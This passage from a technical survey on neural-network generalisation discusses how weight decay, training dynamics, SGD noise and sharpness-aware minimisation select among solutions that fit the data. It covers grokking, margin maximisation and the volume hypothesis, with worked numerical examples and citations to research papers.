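The argument for a product of two numbers also applies to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A neuron that computes a·max(0, w·x) computes the same function if its outer weight a is divided by a positive number and its inner weights w are multiplied by it, so the smallest sum of squared weights that gives this function is 2|a|‖w‖. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* (2023) writes the penalty equivalently as the sum of |a| over all neurons, with every w scaled to length one, which favours functions built from few neurons. If the network also has linear layers, the penalty includes a Schatten quasi-norm of the inner weight matrix, and functions with a small penalty tend to vary along only a few directions of the input.

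Deeper nonlinear networks have no such explicit formula, but they share a scaling rule with the linear case. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) shows that multiplying a function by c multiplies its cost in an L-layer ReLU network by |c|^(2/L).

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, found what the cost tends to as depth grows. The result uses two generalisations of rank. The *Jacobian rank* of f is the largest rank, over all inputs, of the matrix of first derivatives of f. The *bottleneck rank* is the smallest k for which f can first compress its input to k numbers and then compute the output from those numbers alone. For piecewise linear functions on a bounded set of inputs, and networks that are wide enough,

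Jacobian rank ≤ lim R(f)/L ≤ bottleneck rank.

The upper bound comes from a construction in which a few layers compress the input to k numbers, a few more compute the output, and all the layers between them copy the k numbers unchanged. Each copying layer needs k weights equal to 1, which adds k to the norm, so in a very deep network the copying layers contribute nearly all of the norm. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

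In nonlinear networks, this preference for low rank can be too strong. A function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set by projecting the inputs to distinct points on a line and then mapping the line to a path through all the outputs. At a large enough depth, the global minimum is therefore close to rank one even if the true function has rank four. More data counteract this, because a path through more outputs must be longer and steeper, which requires a larger norm. But in Jacot's argument, the number of examples needed to rule out rank-one fits grows exponentially with depth, so the result suggests a range of suitable depths that widens with more data. In one experiment, a 13-layer network learned a rank-4 function of 50 inputs from 500 examples, and its middle layers had a rank of about four.

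*Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) added a correction for finite depth that measures how irregular the function is. The network then balances a low inner dimension against smoothness. When the depth L is large, the number of singular values near 1 in almost every weight matrix equals the function's rank, and the other singular values shrink like 1/√L.

### Weak weight decay and margins

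The logistic loss has no minimum, so in classification there is no perfect fit of smallest norm. The useful quantity is the margin. With labels y_i = ±1, the network classifies example i correctly when y_i f(θ; x_i) is positive, and the normalised margin is the smallest of these values after scaling the weights to norm 1:

γ(θ) = min_i y_i f(θ/‖θ‖; x_i).

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that as λ tends to zero, the normalised margin at the global minimum tends to the largest that the architecture can achieve on the training data. The theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth and width, if the architecture can separate the two classes. It holds because reaching a given loss requires outputs of a certain size, and a network with a larger margin can produce them with smaller weights. The output of an L-layer network scales with the L-th power of the weights,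 so weights with norm s and normalised margin γ give every example an output of at least γs^L on the correct side. With two layers, doubling the margin therefore halves the squared norm needed. Widening the network cannot reduce the largest possible margin, since a wide network can compute any function that a narrow one can with the same weight norm.

Wei and colleagues showed that the penalty can matter for prediction by building a data distribution in d dimensions where only the first two coordinates determine the label. These coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when it is −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. Four ReLU neurons can compute |x_1| − |x_2|, which classifies every point correctly. For a network with one hidden layer and small λ, the global minimum of the regularised loss has a test error of order √(d/n) after n examples,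 so it needs on the order of d examples. The kernel method that corresponds to the same network needs on the order of d². At d = 1,000, the global minimum needs a thousand examples and the kernel method needs a million, up to constant factors.

The kernel method does so much worse because its features are fixed. It uses infinitely many random neurons, nearly all of which mix the two useful coordinates with noise, and it cannot concentrate on the few that don't. The regularised network can align its neurons with the useful coordinates. This result strongly supports the view, but it compares the global minimum with the kernel method and gives little evidence about what ordinary gradient descent would find.

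### Two phases of training

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, followed the run itself. They studied gradient flow with weight decay as λ tends to zero, on smooth losses for which the flow without weight decay stays bounded and converges. Under regularity conditions on the set of fitting solutions, training splits into two phases:

1. Over any fixed length of time, the weights follow the flow without weight decay, which takes them to some point on the set of fitting solutions.
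2. Over times of order 1/λ, they drift along this set, at each moment in the direction within it that reduces ‖θ‖² fastest.

The separation arises because the gradient of the training loss is zero everywhere on the set, so only the penalty pushes the weights there, with a force λθ. The component of this force pointing off the set moves the weights to where the loss is higher, and the loss gradient cancels it after a displacement of order λ. The loss gradient does not oppose the component along the set, so the weights move along the set at a speed proportional to λ.

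The two-weight network shows the drift and its time scale. Under gradient flow, the data term leaves w_1² − w_2² unchanged, while the penalty shrinks it by the factor e^(−2λt). Suppose the target is 1, the first phase ends at the perfect fit (4, ¼), and λ = 0.001. After 1,000 further units of time, the squared norm has fallen from about 16 to about 2.9, and after 2,000 it is about 2.02, close to its minimum of 2. The network's output hardly changes during the drift, so the drift does not improve the test error. In larger networks, solutions that fit the training data but have different norms usually give different predictions on other inputs, and the drift then changes those predictions.

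### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues described networks that fit their training data early, generalise badly for a long time, and then suddenly generalise well. They called this *grokking*. The two-phase account explains it if the first phase ends at a solution that generalises badly and the drift leads to one that generalises well.

Boursier and colleagues tested this by training a product of two factors, with inner dimension 10, on a random half of the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3. They used standard Gaussian starting weights, λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01. By time 1 the training loss was close to zero, but the product had large singular values throughout and predicted the hidden entries badly. From about time 100, all but three of the singular values began to shrink, and by about time 10,000 the product matched the true matrix. The norm of the weights fell over the same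 period, as the theorem predicts. The same pattern appeared in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained on ten points, although the theorem does not cover ReLU.

The drift alone does not explain why the improvement is often abrupt. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved a sharp transition for smooth homogeneous networks, whose output scales by c^L when the weights scale by c. Their starting weights are a fixed vector multiplied by a large factor α, arranged so that the initial output is zero. Weight decay shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt) times that vector while their direction barely changes. As long as αe^(−λt) is large, the output is so sensitive to direction that a tiny turn fits all the data, and the network behaves like a kernel method. This lasts until αe^(−λt) is down to about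 1, at time

t ≈ (1/λ) log α.

Slightly later, the weights come close to a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimising the norm (in regression) or maximising the margin (in classification). The earlier convergence proof for wide networks fails because weight decay moves the weights too far. This argument avoids that problem by tracking the norm and direction of the weights separately.

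Lyu and colleagues trained a network to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table, which has rank one, from 5 per cent of its entries. At first the network filled the unseen entries with zeros, as the kernel theory predicts and as the identity does in the 2 × 2 example. The training loss fell in about ten steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million. With α = 10, a step size of 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the formula gives about 230,000 steps, which is fair agreement for a result about the limit of large α. They also reproduced grokking in addition modulo 97, using 40 per cent of the possible sums. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons reached 100 per cent training accuracy within a million steps, while its accuracy on new sums was no better than chance. It needed about ten times as many steps to get the new sums right. Increasing the weight decay made the network generalise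 sooner, but too much stopped it from fitting the training data at all.

Other measurements support the time scale. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) finds that, in 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a parity task, the delay is inversely proportional to λ (R² = 0.97) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92). *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) studies training with momentum, which carries a fraction β of each step into the next. It derives a delay of order (1 − β)/(ηλ) for linear models and finds the same scaling in modular addition. With β = 0.9, the delay is a tenth of what it would be without momentum.

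Wang and colleagues connect this to their error bound, which includes a term for how much the network's output varies around each training example. They prove that the corresponding variation in each layer shrinks if the network is close to homogeneous and training stays long enough in a region near the global minima where the objective and its gradient are small. They describe grokking as the worst case, in which the variation falls long after the loss does.

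### When a small norm is the wrong kind of simplicity

The norm of the weights cannot measure simplicity on its own. As Lyu and colleagues point out, multiplying all the weights of a homogeneous ReLU classifier by a positive constant leaves its decisions unchanged, so the same classifier can have any positive norm. Simplicity has to be judged by comparing the norms that different functions need to fit the same data with the same margin. Even then, a small norm helps only if the architecture can represent the true function with a small norm.

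Lyu and colleagues ran two experiments on a two-layer diagonal network in which the norm drifted downwards in the same way, but test accuracy rose in one and fell in the other. Training such a network first favours a large margin relative to the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector (the kernel phase), and later a large margin relative to the sum of the absolute coefficients. In the first experiment, the labels depended on only 3 of 100,000 inputs, and the network trained on 256 examples. The early solution failed to generalise, and the late one reached 100 per cent test accuracy. In the second, a dense combination of inputs separated the classes by a wide gap. The network predicted perfectly at first, but with longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Lyu and colleagues call this fall *misgrokking*.

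Small changes in the norm can have the same effect. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) considers noiseless linear regression with far more features than examples and a target with few nonzero coefficients. It constructs a family of norms, all fairly close to the sum of absolute values, and for each norm takes the smallest solution that fits the data perfectly. This solution recovers the target exactly on one side of a threshold within the family, but on the other side its error is as large as that of always predicting zero.

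A useful feature can also incur a large penalty just because its scale is small. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model with d inputs of pure noise and one reliable input, which equals the label times a small number ε. The reliable input passes through two weights, u and v, so it contributes c times the label, where c = εuv. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the smallest penalty for this contribution is (λ/ε)|c|, which is 100λ|c| when ε = 0.01. With n examples, n > d and small λ, c at the global minimum is about 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)), or zero if that is negative. For n = 400, d = 360 and λ = 0.001, this formula gives c = 0.9 at ε = 0.1 but c = 0 at ε = 0.01, so in the second case weight decay removes the only informative input.

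Their model also generalises late when λ = 0, because a weak signal takes a long time to learn. Weight decay is therefore one of several causes of late generalisation. Boursier and colleagues had written that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The model uses squared error, but it conflicts with their claim less than it seems to. With fewer noise inputs than examples, the noise can produce high training accuracy but not zero training loss, so the network has not yet interpolated the training data during the delay.

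Some evidence suggests that the norm is not the best signal of when grokking will happen. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a control experiment with matched norms, in which generalisation came just after a fall in spectral entropy, not an expansion of the norm. Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network's internal representation spreads over different directions. A fall in spectral entropy is closer to a fall in rank than to a fall in total norm, so the result is stronger evidence against the norm as a direct cause than against a preference for simple functions.

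### Solutions that training need not reach

Most of the theorems above describe a global minimum. Whether gradient descent reaches it depends on the architecture, but with two linear layers it does. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, note that the regularised loss for matrix completion then has only global minima and strict saddles, so descent from a random start almost surely finds the solution that the nuclear norm selects. For symmetric d × d matrices of fixed low rank whose information is well spread over the entries, Lyu and colleagues proved that gradient flow with weight decay recovers the full matrix from about d log² d random entries, with an error proportional to √λ.

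With three or more linear layers, the penalty creates local minima of several ranks, and gradient descent can stop at one whose rank is too high. An obstacle like this is expected because finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits given entries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Wang and Jacot prove that SGD can jump from a minimum of higher rank to one of lower rank but never back, if λ and the step size are small enough. A jump can happen when the random batches keep drawing from the same few columns for so long that weight decay erases the others. They acknowledge that the wait can be extremely long. For a 20 × 20 matrix, a target rank of 3 and a stretch of 100,000 steps, their lower bound on the probability is (3/20)^100,000, or about 10^(−82,000). In practice, jumps can come much sooner with strong weight decay and large steps. On a 2 × 2 problem, all five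 of their four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, though none of the five three-layer networks did.

The guarantees are weaker for nonlinear networks. Wei and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches the regularised global minimum, but their result covers only infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and requires added noise that amounts to restarting a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step. The two-phase theorem follows the actual training run, but the drift may end at any point where the norm is stationary along the set of fitting solutions, and that point need not have the smallest norm. The theorem also excludes classification problems in which the network can separate the classes perfectly. It assumes that the set of fitting solutions is smooth. For factorised matrices, this assumption fails at the low-rank factorisations, which is where the drift led in the matrix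 experiment. Boursier and colleagues leave these degenerate points as an open problem.

Stopping short of the global minimum can even help. In very deep nonlinear networks, the global minimum is close to rank one and can miss the true function. Yet Jacot never saw gradient descent converge to a solution whose rank was too low, probably because training stops at one of the many other local minima. Jacot also suggests that gradient descent avoids the rank-one fits because they are very steep functions. In networks with one hidden layer and a single input, steep functions are known to lie at sharp minima, where gradient descent with a large step size cannot settle.

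## The view that the training path selects the solution

Networks often predict well even when engineers train them without any penalty, and supporters of the third view attribute this to the training procedure. Take the model ax + bx², which fits the training points (0, 0) and (1, 1) whenever a + b = 1. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 always changes a and b by the same amount, so it ends at a = b = ½. From a = 1, b = 0, it does not move because the model already fits. In linear regression generally, gradient descent with small steps ends at the fitting solution closest to its start. That solution need not generalise well. If the true function is y = x, for example, the run from zero ends at the wrong solution.

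For deep networks, theorists have studied two preferences in most detail: one for large margins in classification, the other for flat minima.

### Large margins without a penalty

Most of the margin theory concerns homogeneous networks, whose output scales by c^L when the weights scale by c. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. Their decisions depend only on the direction of the weights, so theorists again compare solutions by the normalised margin, which is the smallest y_i f(θ; x_i) over the training examples when the weights are rescaled to norm 1.

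Write q_i = y_i f(θ; x_i) and take the loss Σ e^(−q_i), which behaves like the logistic loss when the q_i are large. Differentiating the scaling rule with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇q_i = Lq_i. Under gradient flow, therefore,

d(½‖θ‖²)/dt = Σ e^(−q_i) θ·∇q_i = L Σ e^(−q_i) q_i.

Once the network classifies every example correctly, all the q_i are positive and the norm keeps growing. Training then has no stationary point at which to stop, because a zero gradient would make the right-hand side zero. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that the norm grows without limit, but only as (log t)^(1/L). For a three-layer network, doubling the norm means raising t to the eighth power, for example from 10⁶ to 10⁴⁸.

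The direction of the weights changes too. If example i has margin γ_i after scaling, it contributes exp(−‖θ‖^L γ_i) to the loss. With ‖θ‖^L = 100 and margins of 0.1 and 0.2, the first example contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second. The examples with the smallest margins therefore dominate the gradient, which turns the weights in a direction that increases those margins. Lyu and Li made this precise with a smoothed margin, log(1/ℒ)/‖θ‖^L, where ℒ is the summed loss. Once ℒ is below 1, the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction changes.

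They also identified where the direction can end up. Consider the maximum-margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to q_i(θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

A point that satisfies the constraints is a stationary point of this problem, or KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), if θ = Σ μ_i ∇q_i(θ) with every μ_i ≥ 0, and μ_i = 0 unless q_i = 1. Gradient flow moves the weights by Σ e^(−q_i)∇q_i. If the direction of the weights converges, this sum must end up pointing the same way as θ, and almost all of it must come from the examples with the smallest margin. Lyu and Li proved that any limiting direction is that of a KKT point. Ji and Telgarsky proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) that the direction does converge under gradient flow.

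The process is also slow in practice. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on the MNIST digits with a constant step size, and after 10,000 passes through the data its normalised margin was only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³, by which time the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

### Stationary points with poor margins

At a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, no small change to the weights improves the solution to first order, but a second-order improvement may still exist. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) showed that gradient flow can end at points where such an improvement exists, which are therefore not local optima of the problem.

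Their simplest example is a two-layer diagonal network, f = u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2, with a single training example x = (1, 2) labelled +1. Both layers start at (1, 0). The gradient for u_2 is proportional to v_2 and vice versa, so both stay at zero and the weights keep their direction. Scaled to an output of 1, this solution has a squared norm of 2. Changing both layers to (√(1 − ε), √(ε/2)) keeps the output at 1 and lowers the squared norm to 2 − ε. At ε = 1 the network uses only x_2 and the squared norm is 1.

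A random start would not contain exact zeros, but u_2 and v_2 could still take too long to catch up with u_1 and v_1. Suppose u_2 and v_2 start at 0.01. Under gradient flow, they have grown to 0.01s² by the time u_1 and v_1 reach s, so the two pairs are equal only when all four weights reach 100. The output is then 30,000 and the loss is about e^(−30,000). Reaching that point takes more than 10^13,000 units of time, which is longer than any real run.

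In fully connected ReLU networks, the failure can occur from ordinary random starting weights. Vardi and colleagues used two hidden neurons and two examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. There is a fixed positive probability that the first neuron starts active on both examples with a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither. The second neuron then never receives a gradient, so the first must fit both examples alone. This requires a squared norm of 8, whereas using one neuron per example would require only about 3.9. Moving the two inputs closer to opposite directions makes the gap arbitrarily large.

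The same paper has positive results, mostly for linear networks. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, the limiting direction is globally optimal. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, it is locally optimal if every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input on every training example. In diagonal networks with three or more layers, this condition does not guarantee local optimality. For example, if the only training example is (1, 1) and all weights start at 1, symmetry keeps the two coordinates equal. With three layers, this equal split has a squared norm of about 3.8, while a solution using only one coordinate can have a squared norm of 3. Depth strengthens the global optimum's preference for sparse solutions, but gradient flow does not reach the sparse solution in this example.

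### Other architectures and other optimisers

Added constants, residual connections and smooth activations such as GELU all break the scaling rule. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theory to networks that are nearly homogeneous of some order M. This means that θ·∇f differs from Mf by an amount that grows no faster than ‖θ‖^(M−1). As its weights grow, such a network approaches a homogeneous one,

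f_H(θ; x) = lim f(rθ; x)/r^M as r → ∞,

and the limiting direction is that of a KKT point of the margin problem for f_H. For the residual network (1 + w_1w_2)x, M is 2 and f_H is w_1w_2x, so the skip connection drops out.

The results on margin growth and convergence of direction cover standard residual networks without batch normalisation. The KKT result needs a smooth network. For smooth networks, the theory also allows any constant step size, provided the loss first falls below a threshold, which is lower for larger step sizes and greater departures from homogeneity. Cai and colleagues leave out normalisation layers and softmax attention, so their results do not apply to standard transformers. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) gives a partial result for attention by proving a maximum-margin bias for a minimal attention model trained with squared error.

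Large steps early in training are harder to analyse. According to *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026), the theory for neural networks mostly assumes either linearly separable data or steps small enough that the loss falls steadily. The paper exactly solves one case where neither assumption holds, a tiny ReLU network with three training points, and finds that the weights still diverge along a maximum-margin direction.

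Different optimisers favour different margins. Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest absolute weight rather than the Euclidean norm of the weights. For a linear classifier with the single example (1, 2), gradient descent tends to weights proportional to (1, 2), while the margin that Adam favours is largest at weights proportional to (1, 1). Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole weight matrices, favours a large margin relative to the largest singular value in any layer.

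These theorems assume that the direction converges and that the learning rate decays fast enough. *Watch Your Step* (2026) shows that Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule. The small constant that prevents division by zero can also matter. In 2021, Wang and co-authors kept this constant, which eventually dominates as the gradients vanish, and so concluded that a variant of Adam maximises the Euclidean margin. Gronich and Vardi leave it out because it is typically negligible throughout an actual run.

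### Step sizes that rule out sharp minima

With squared error, the minima lie at finite weights, and the step size limits which of them a run can settle at. In the two-weight network with w_1w_2 = 1, full-batch gradient descent can settle only at minima with sharpness at most 2/η, where the squared norm is at most 1/η. A larger step size therefore lowers the limit on the squared norm, the same quantity that weight decay reduces.

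Random batches make the limit stricter. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) studies SGD with one example per step near a minimum that interpolates the data. If small deviations from the minimum do not grow on average, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) is at most 2/η.

An example with 100 training points shows why the trace matters. Suppose the gradients of the 100 predictions are perpendicular and each has squared length s. An SGD step on one point multiplies that point's error by 1 − ηs, so stability requires s ≤ 2/η. The full-batch loss averages over all the points, so its curvature in each of the 100 gradient directions is s/100, and these curvatures add up to a trace of s. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, SGD is stable only for s up to 20, but full-batch gradient descent is stable for s up to 2,000.

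If a minimum is too sharp, SGD leaves it quickly. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, showed that the noise is concentrated in the sharp directions and proportional to the loss. A small deviation therefore produces more noise, which enlarges the deviation, so SGD escapes exponentially fast. They proved this noise structure for linear networks and random-feature models and observed it in nonlinear networks. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that switched from full-batch gradient descent to SGD just before the run converged. The weights left the minimum they were approaching and converged to another with a slightly lower test error.

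Wu and Su connected stability to generalisation in two models. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the stability limits for SGD and full-batch gradient descent both bound a norm that controls the gap between training and test error. For two-layer diagonal linear networks, the SGD limit bounds the sum of the absolute coefficients, but the full-batch limit bounds only the largest coefficient, which is too weak to guarantee good predictions. Experiments are the main way to test whether flatness predicts test error in deep networks.

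### How noise moves the weights along a valley

The stability limits only exclude minima. Noise can also move the weights steadily among the minima that remain. Two weights are enough to derive the effect. Let a be the position along a valley and b the position across it, with

ℒ(a, b) = ½h(a)b².

Every point with b = 0 has zero loss, and h(a) > 0 is the curvature across the valley there. Suppose each step adds fresh random noise of variance σ² to the labels. The network's output changes by √h per unit of b, so a label error of ε shifts the gradient in b by ε√h. This shift has mean zero and variance σ²h.

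1. Across the valley, each step multiplies b by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²σ²h. The variance V of b settles where V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²h, which gives V = ησ²/(2 − ηh), or about ησ²/2 for small steps. Bach (2026), in *Asymptotic analyses of stochastic gradient descent*, works out the same kind of balance for general quadratic functions.
2. Along the valley, the gradient is ½h′(a)b² plus noise with mean zero. Since b² averages V instead of zero, a moves on average by −η · ½h′(a)V per step, which is about

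−(η²σ²/4) h′(a).

The noise pushes b equally often in either direction, but it always moves a towards lower curvature. For h(a) = 1 + a², η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, each step reduces a by about 0.5 per cent, so a falls by 63 per cent in roughly 200 steps. At η = 0.01, the same fall takes about 20,000 steps.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended this argument to valleys of any dimension. Label noise makes the weights drift towards a lower Hessian trace, and they move substantially over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². The paper applies this result to a linear model with d inputs, κ of which matter, and writes each coefficient in terms of products of weights. From any start, SGD with label noise learns the model from about κ log d examples, while gradient descent started in the kernel regime needs on the order of d. For κ = 3 and d = 100,000, that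 is about 35 examples against 100,000, up to constant factors. For deeper nonlinear networks, the theory describes the drift but does not show that it reaches a flattest solution.

Unlike label noise, ordinary batch noise disappears when the network fits every example exactly. V is then zero, and so is the drift. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tested label noise on networks that already had 100 per cent training accuracy but generalised poorly. Ordinary SGD would stay at such a solution if the training loss were exactly zero. Flipping each label with probability 0.2 moved the networks to flatter solutions that generalised much better. Despite the deliberately bad start, their accuracy came within 1 per cent of that of ordinary SGD from a random start.

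The noise does not always favour flatness. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD reduces the fluctuation of its gradients, which coincides with reducing curvature only in special cases. For example, suppose the valley has two directions across it, one for each output of the network, with curvatures h_1 and h_2 and label-noise variances σ_1² and σ_2². The same derivation then gives a drift that lowers σ_1²h_1 + σ_2²h_2. Suppose also that moving along the valley changes the curvatures to 1/c and c. Their sum, the trace, is lowest at c = 1, where it equals 2, and the drift leads there if the noise variances are equal. If the first output has 100 times the noise variance of the second, the drift leads to c = 10, where the trace is 10.1.

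Xu and colleagues solved this problem for deep linear networks by assuming that SGD minimises gradient fluctuations. In this setting, SGD reaches the flattest solution if and only if the noise is the same across all outputs, and strongly unequal noise can lead to arbitrarily sharp solutions. They saw the same tendency in small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Their results are evidence against a general preference for flatness, but they support the wider claim that training noise affects which solution a run reaches.

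### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flat minima are desirable, one can ask for them directly. Foret and colleagues proposed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020. It replaces the loss at θ by the worst loss within a distance ρ:

minimise over θ the maximum of ℒ(θ + e) over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding this maximum exactly is too expensive, so each step of SAM approximates it:

1. Climb a distance ρ in the direction of steepest increase, e = ρ∇ℒ(θ)/‖∇ℒ(θ)‖.
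2. Compute the gradient at θ + e and apply it to the original weights, θ ← θ − η∇ℒ(θ + e).

Each step therefore needs two gradients instead of one. For small ρ, the second gradient is roughly ∇ℒ + ρH∇ℒ/‖∇ℒ‖, where H is the Hessian. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) uses this expansion to explain how SAM gets information about curvature without computing H.

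In the two-weight valley, the gradient near the floor points almost straight across, so SAM's ascent step changes b by about ρ. At the point it reaches, the gradient along the valley is about ½h′(a)ρ², so a moves by about −½ηρ²h′(a) per step. The constant ρ² replaces the variance V that label noise produces. SAM's drift requires no noise and is proportional to η instead of η².

The approximation can fail on less regular surfaces. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that following the gradient from the estimated highest point may not lower the highest loss in the neighbourhood. It proposes a variant that explicitly estimates the direction of the maximum, and reports better generalisation.

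### What weight decay adds on this view

On this view, weight decay mostly helps gradient descent reach solutions it already tends towards. Lyu and Li note that in linear logistic regression, gradient descent without a penalty converges to the same direction as the regularised minimum does when λ tends to zero. The two are still closely related in homogeneous networks, where a stationary point of the regularised loss satisfies λθ = Σ e^(−q_i)∇q_i, so θ is again a positive combination of the gradients ∇q_i. *ImpMIA* (2025) likewise finds that adding weight decay leads to the same final equations. The penalty keeps the norm of the weights finite, and for small λ the examples with the smallest margins still dominate the sum.

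Even so, the penalty can determine which solution training reaches in a realistic amount of time. In the diagonal network with x = (1, 2) and the second pair of weights starting at 0.01, gradient flow without the penalty takes more than 10^13,000 units of time for the second pair to catch up. With λ = 0.001, the first pair stops growing once the loss has fallen to λ. The second pair then grows at a rate of about λ and catches up after about 4,000 units of time. The penalty doesn't help from the original starting point, where the second pair is exactly zero, because those weights still stay at zero.

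If the penalty selects the solution, changing the step size, batch size or starting weights at a fixed λ should make little difference, as long as each run reaches the global minimum. If the training path selects it, these choices should change the network's predictions, and training should still find good solutions at λ = 0. The effect of weight decay can also depend on the optimiser. Gronich and Vardi cite a result of Xie and Li on AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. When AdamW converges, its solution meets the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a limit on the size of any single weight, so its decay does not act like a penalty on the sum of squared weights.

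Researchers also disagree about whether weights should stay small. *On Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks based on Loss Surface Implicit Regularization* (Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber, 2022) cites experiments in which trained weights moved far from both the origin and their starting values, and farther with more data. Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber take this as evidence against explanations that assume small norms. They instead propose that noisy descent stays near minima of the expected loss, which they prove under strong assumptions about the shape of that loss.

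Flatness and a small norm can favour opposite solutions. Suppose a two-layer diagonal network has two inputs, and in the training data the first equals the label and the second is a hundredth of it. Fitting the labels takes a coefficient of 1 on the first input or 100 on the second, so weight decay favours the first. The trace of the Hessian depends on each coefficient multiplied by the mean square of its input. Its minimum is 2 for the solution that uses only the first input and 0.02 for the one that uses only the second, so label noise moves the weights towards the second. Which solution generalises better depends on which input remains reliable on new data.

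## The view that most solutions that fit the data generalise

The fourth view is that networks predict well mainly because their architecture makes good solutions fill most of the volume of weight settings that fit the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues named this the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023).

The network made of L numbers shows how an architecture can favour some functions. If each weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability that the product of the weights lies within 0.01 of zero is 1 per cent with one layer, 5.6 per cent with two and 98 per cent with ten. Most of the volume of the ten-layer network's weight space therefore belongs to functions that hardly depend on the input. This helps only if the true function also hardly depends on the input. The probability of a product between 0.4 and 0.6 is one in ten with one layer and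 about one in 40 million with ten. Because which solutions generalise depends on the target, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, treat the preference for simple functions as the more basic fact.

### How many examples a random search needs

The simplest search is guess and check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution until the network fits all n training examples. Let p be the probability that a single draw gives a network that computes the true function, and suppose the labels contain no errors.

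1. The true function always fits, so each draw fits with probability at least p, and the search takes at most 1/p draws on average.
2. A function with a test error above ε gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all n right with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. The probability that the search returns a bad function is the probability that a draw is bad and fits, divided by the probability that it fits. Averaged over training sets, the numerator is at most e^(−εn). The denominator is never below p.

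The search therefore fails with probability at most e^(−εn)/p, which is below δ once

n ≥ (log(1/p) + log(1/δ))/ε.

For p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this formula gives about 4,700 examples. For p = 10⁻²⁰⁰, it gives only about twice as many. The formula does not include the number of weights. The argument describes a typical fit, not a practical way to train, because nobody could run a search of 10¹⁰⁰ draws. Pakman and colleagues credit the reasoning to two 2024 papers, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues.

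### Why the true function might have enough volume

The number of examples required now depends mainly on p. If a network has 75,958 weights, each either −1 or 1, and only one setting of them computes the true function, then p is 2^(−75,958) and the formula requires about a million examples at ε = 0.05.

Redundancy can make p much larger. Suppose a small network with w neurons per layer computes the true function, and the trained network has D layers of W neurons. Let each weight take one of Q values, including 0 and 1. Reproducing the small network inside the large one only requires fixing the weights that enter w neurons in each layer. Some of these copy the small network's weights, and those coming from surplus neurons are zero. Surplus layers pass their input on unchanged. The other weights can take any values, so only about wWD of the W²D weights have to be right, and p is at least about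 Q^(−wWD). With w = 10 and W = 1,000, log(1/p) is at most a hundredth of what it would be if every weight mattered.

With continuous weights, any exact setting has probability zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, get round this by letting each weight vary slightly around its value. They prove that if a network of width w and depth d closely approximates the true function, then a uniformly random fit with bounded weights misses by more than a chosen tolerance on a fraction of new inputs of order

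wdWD/n,

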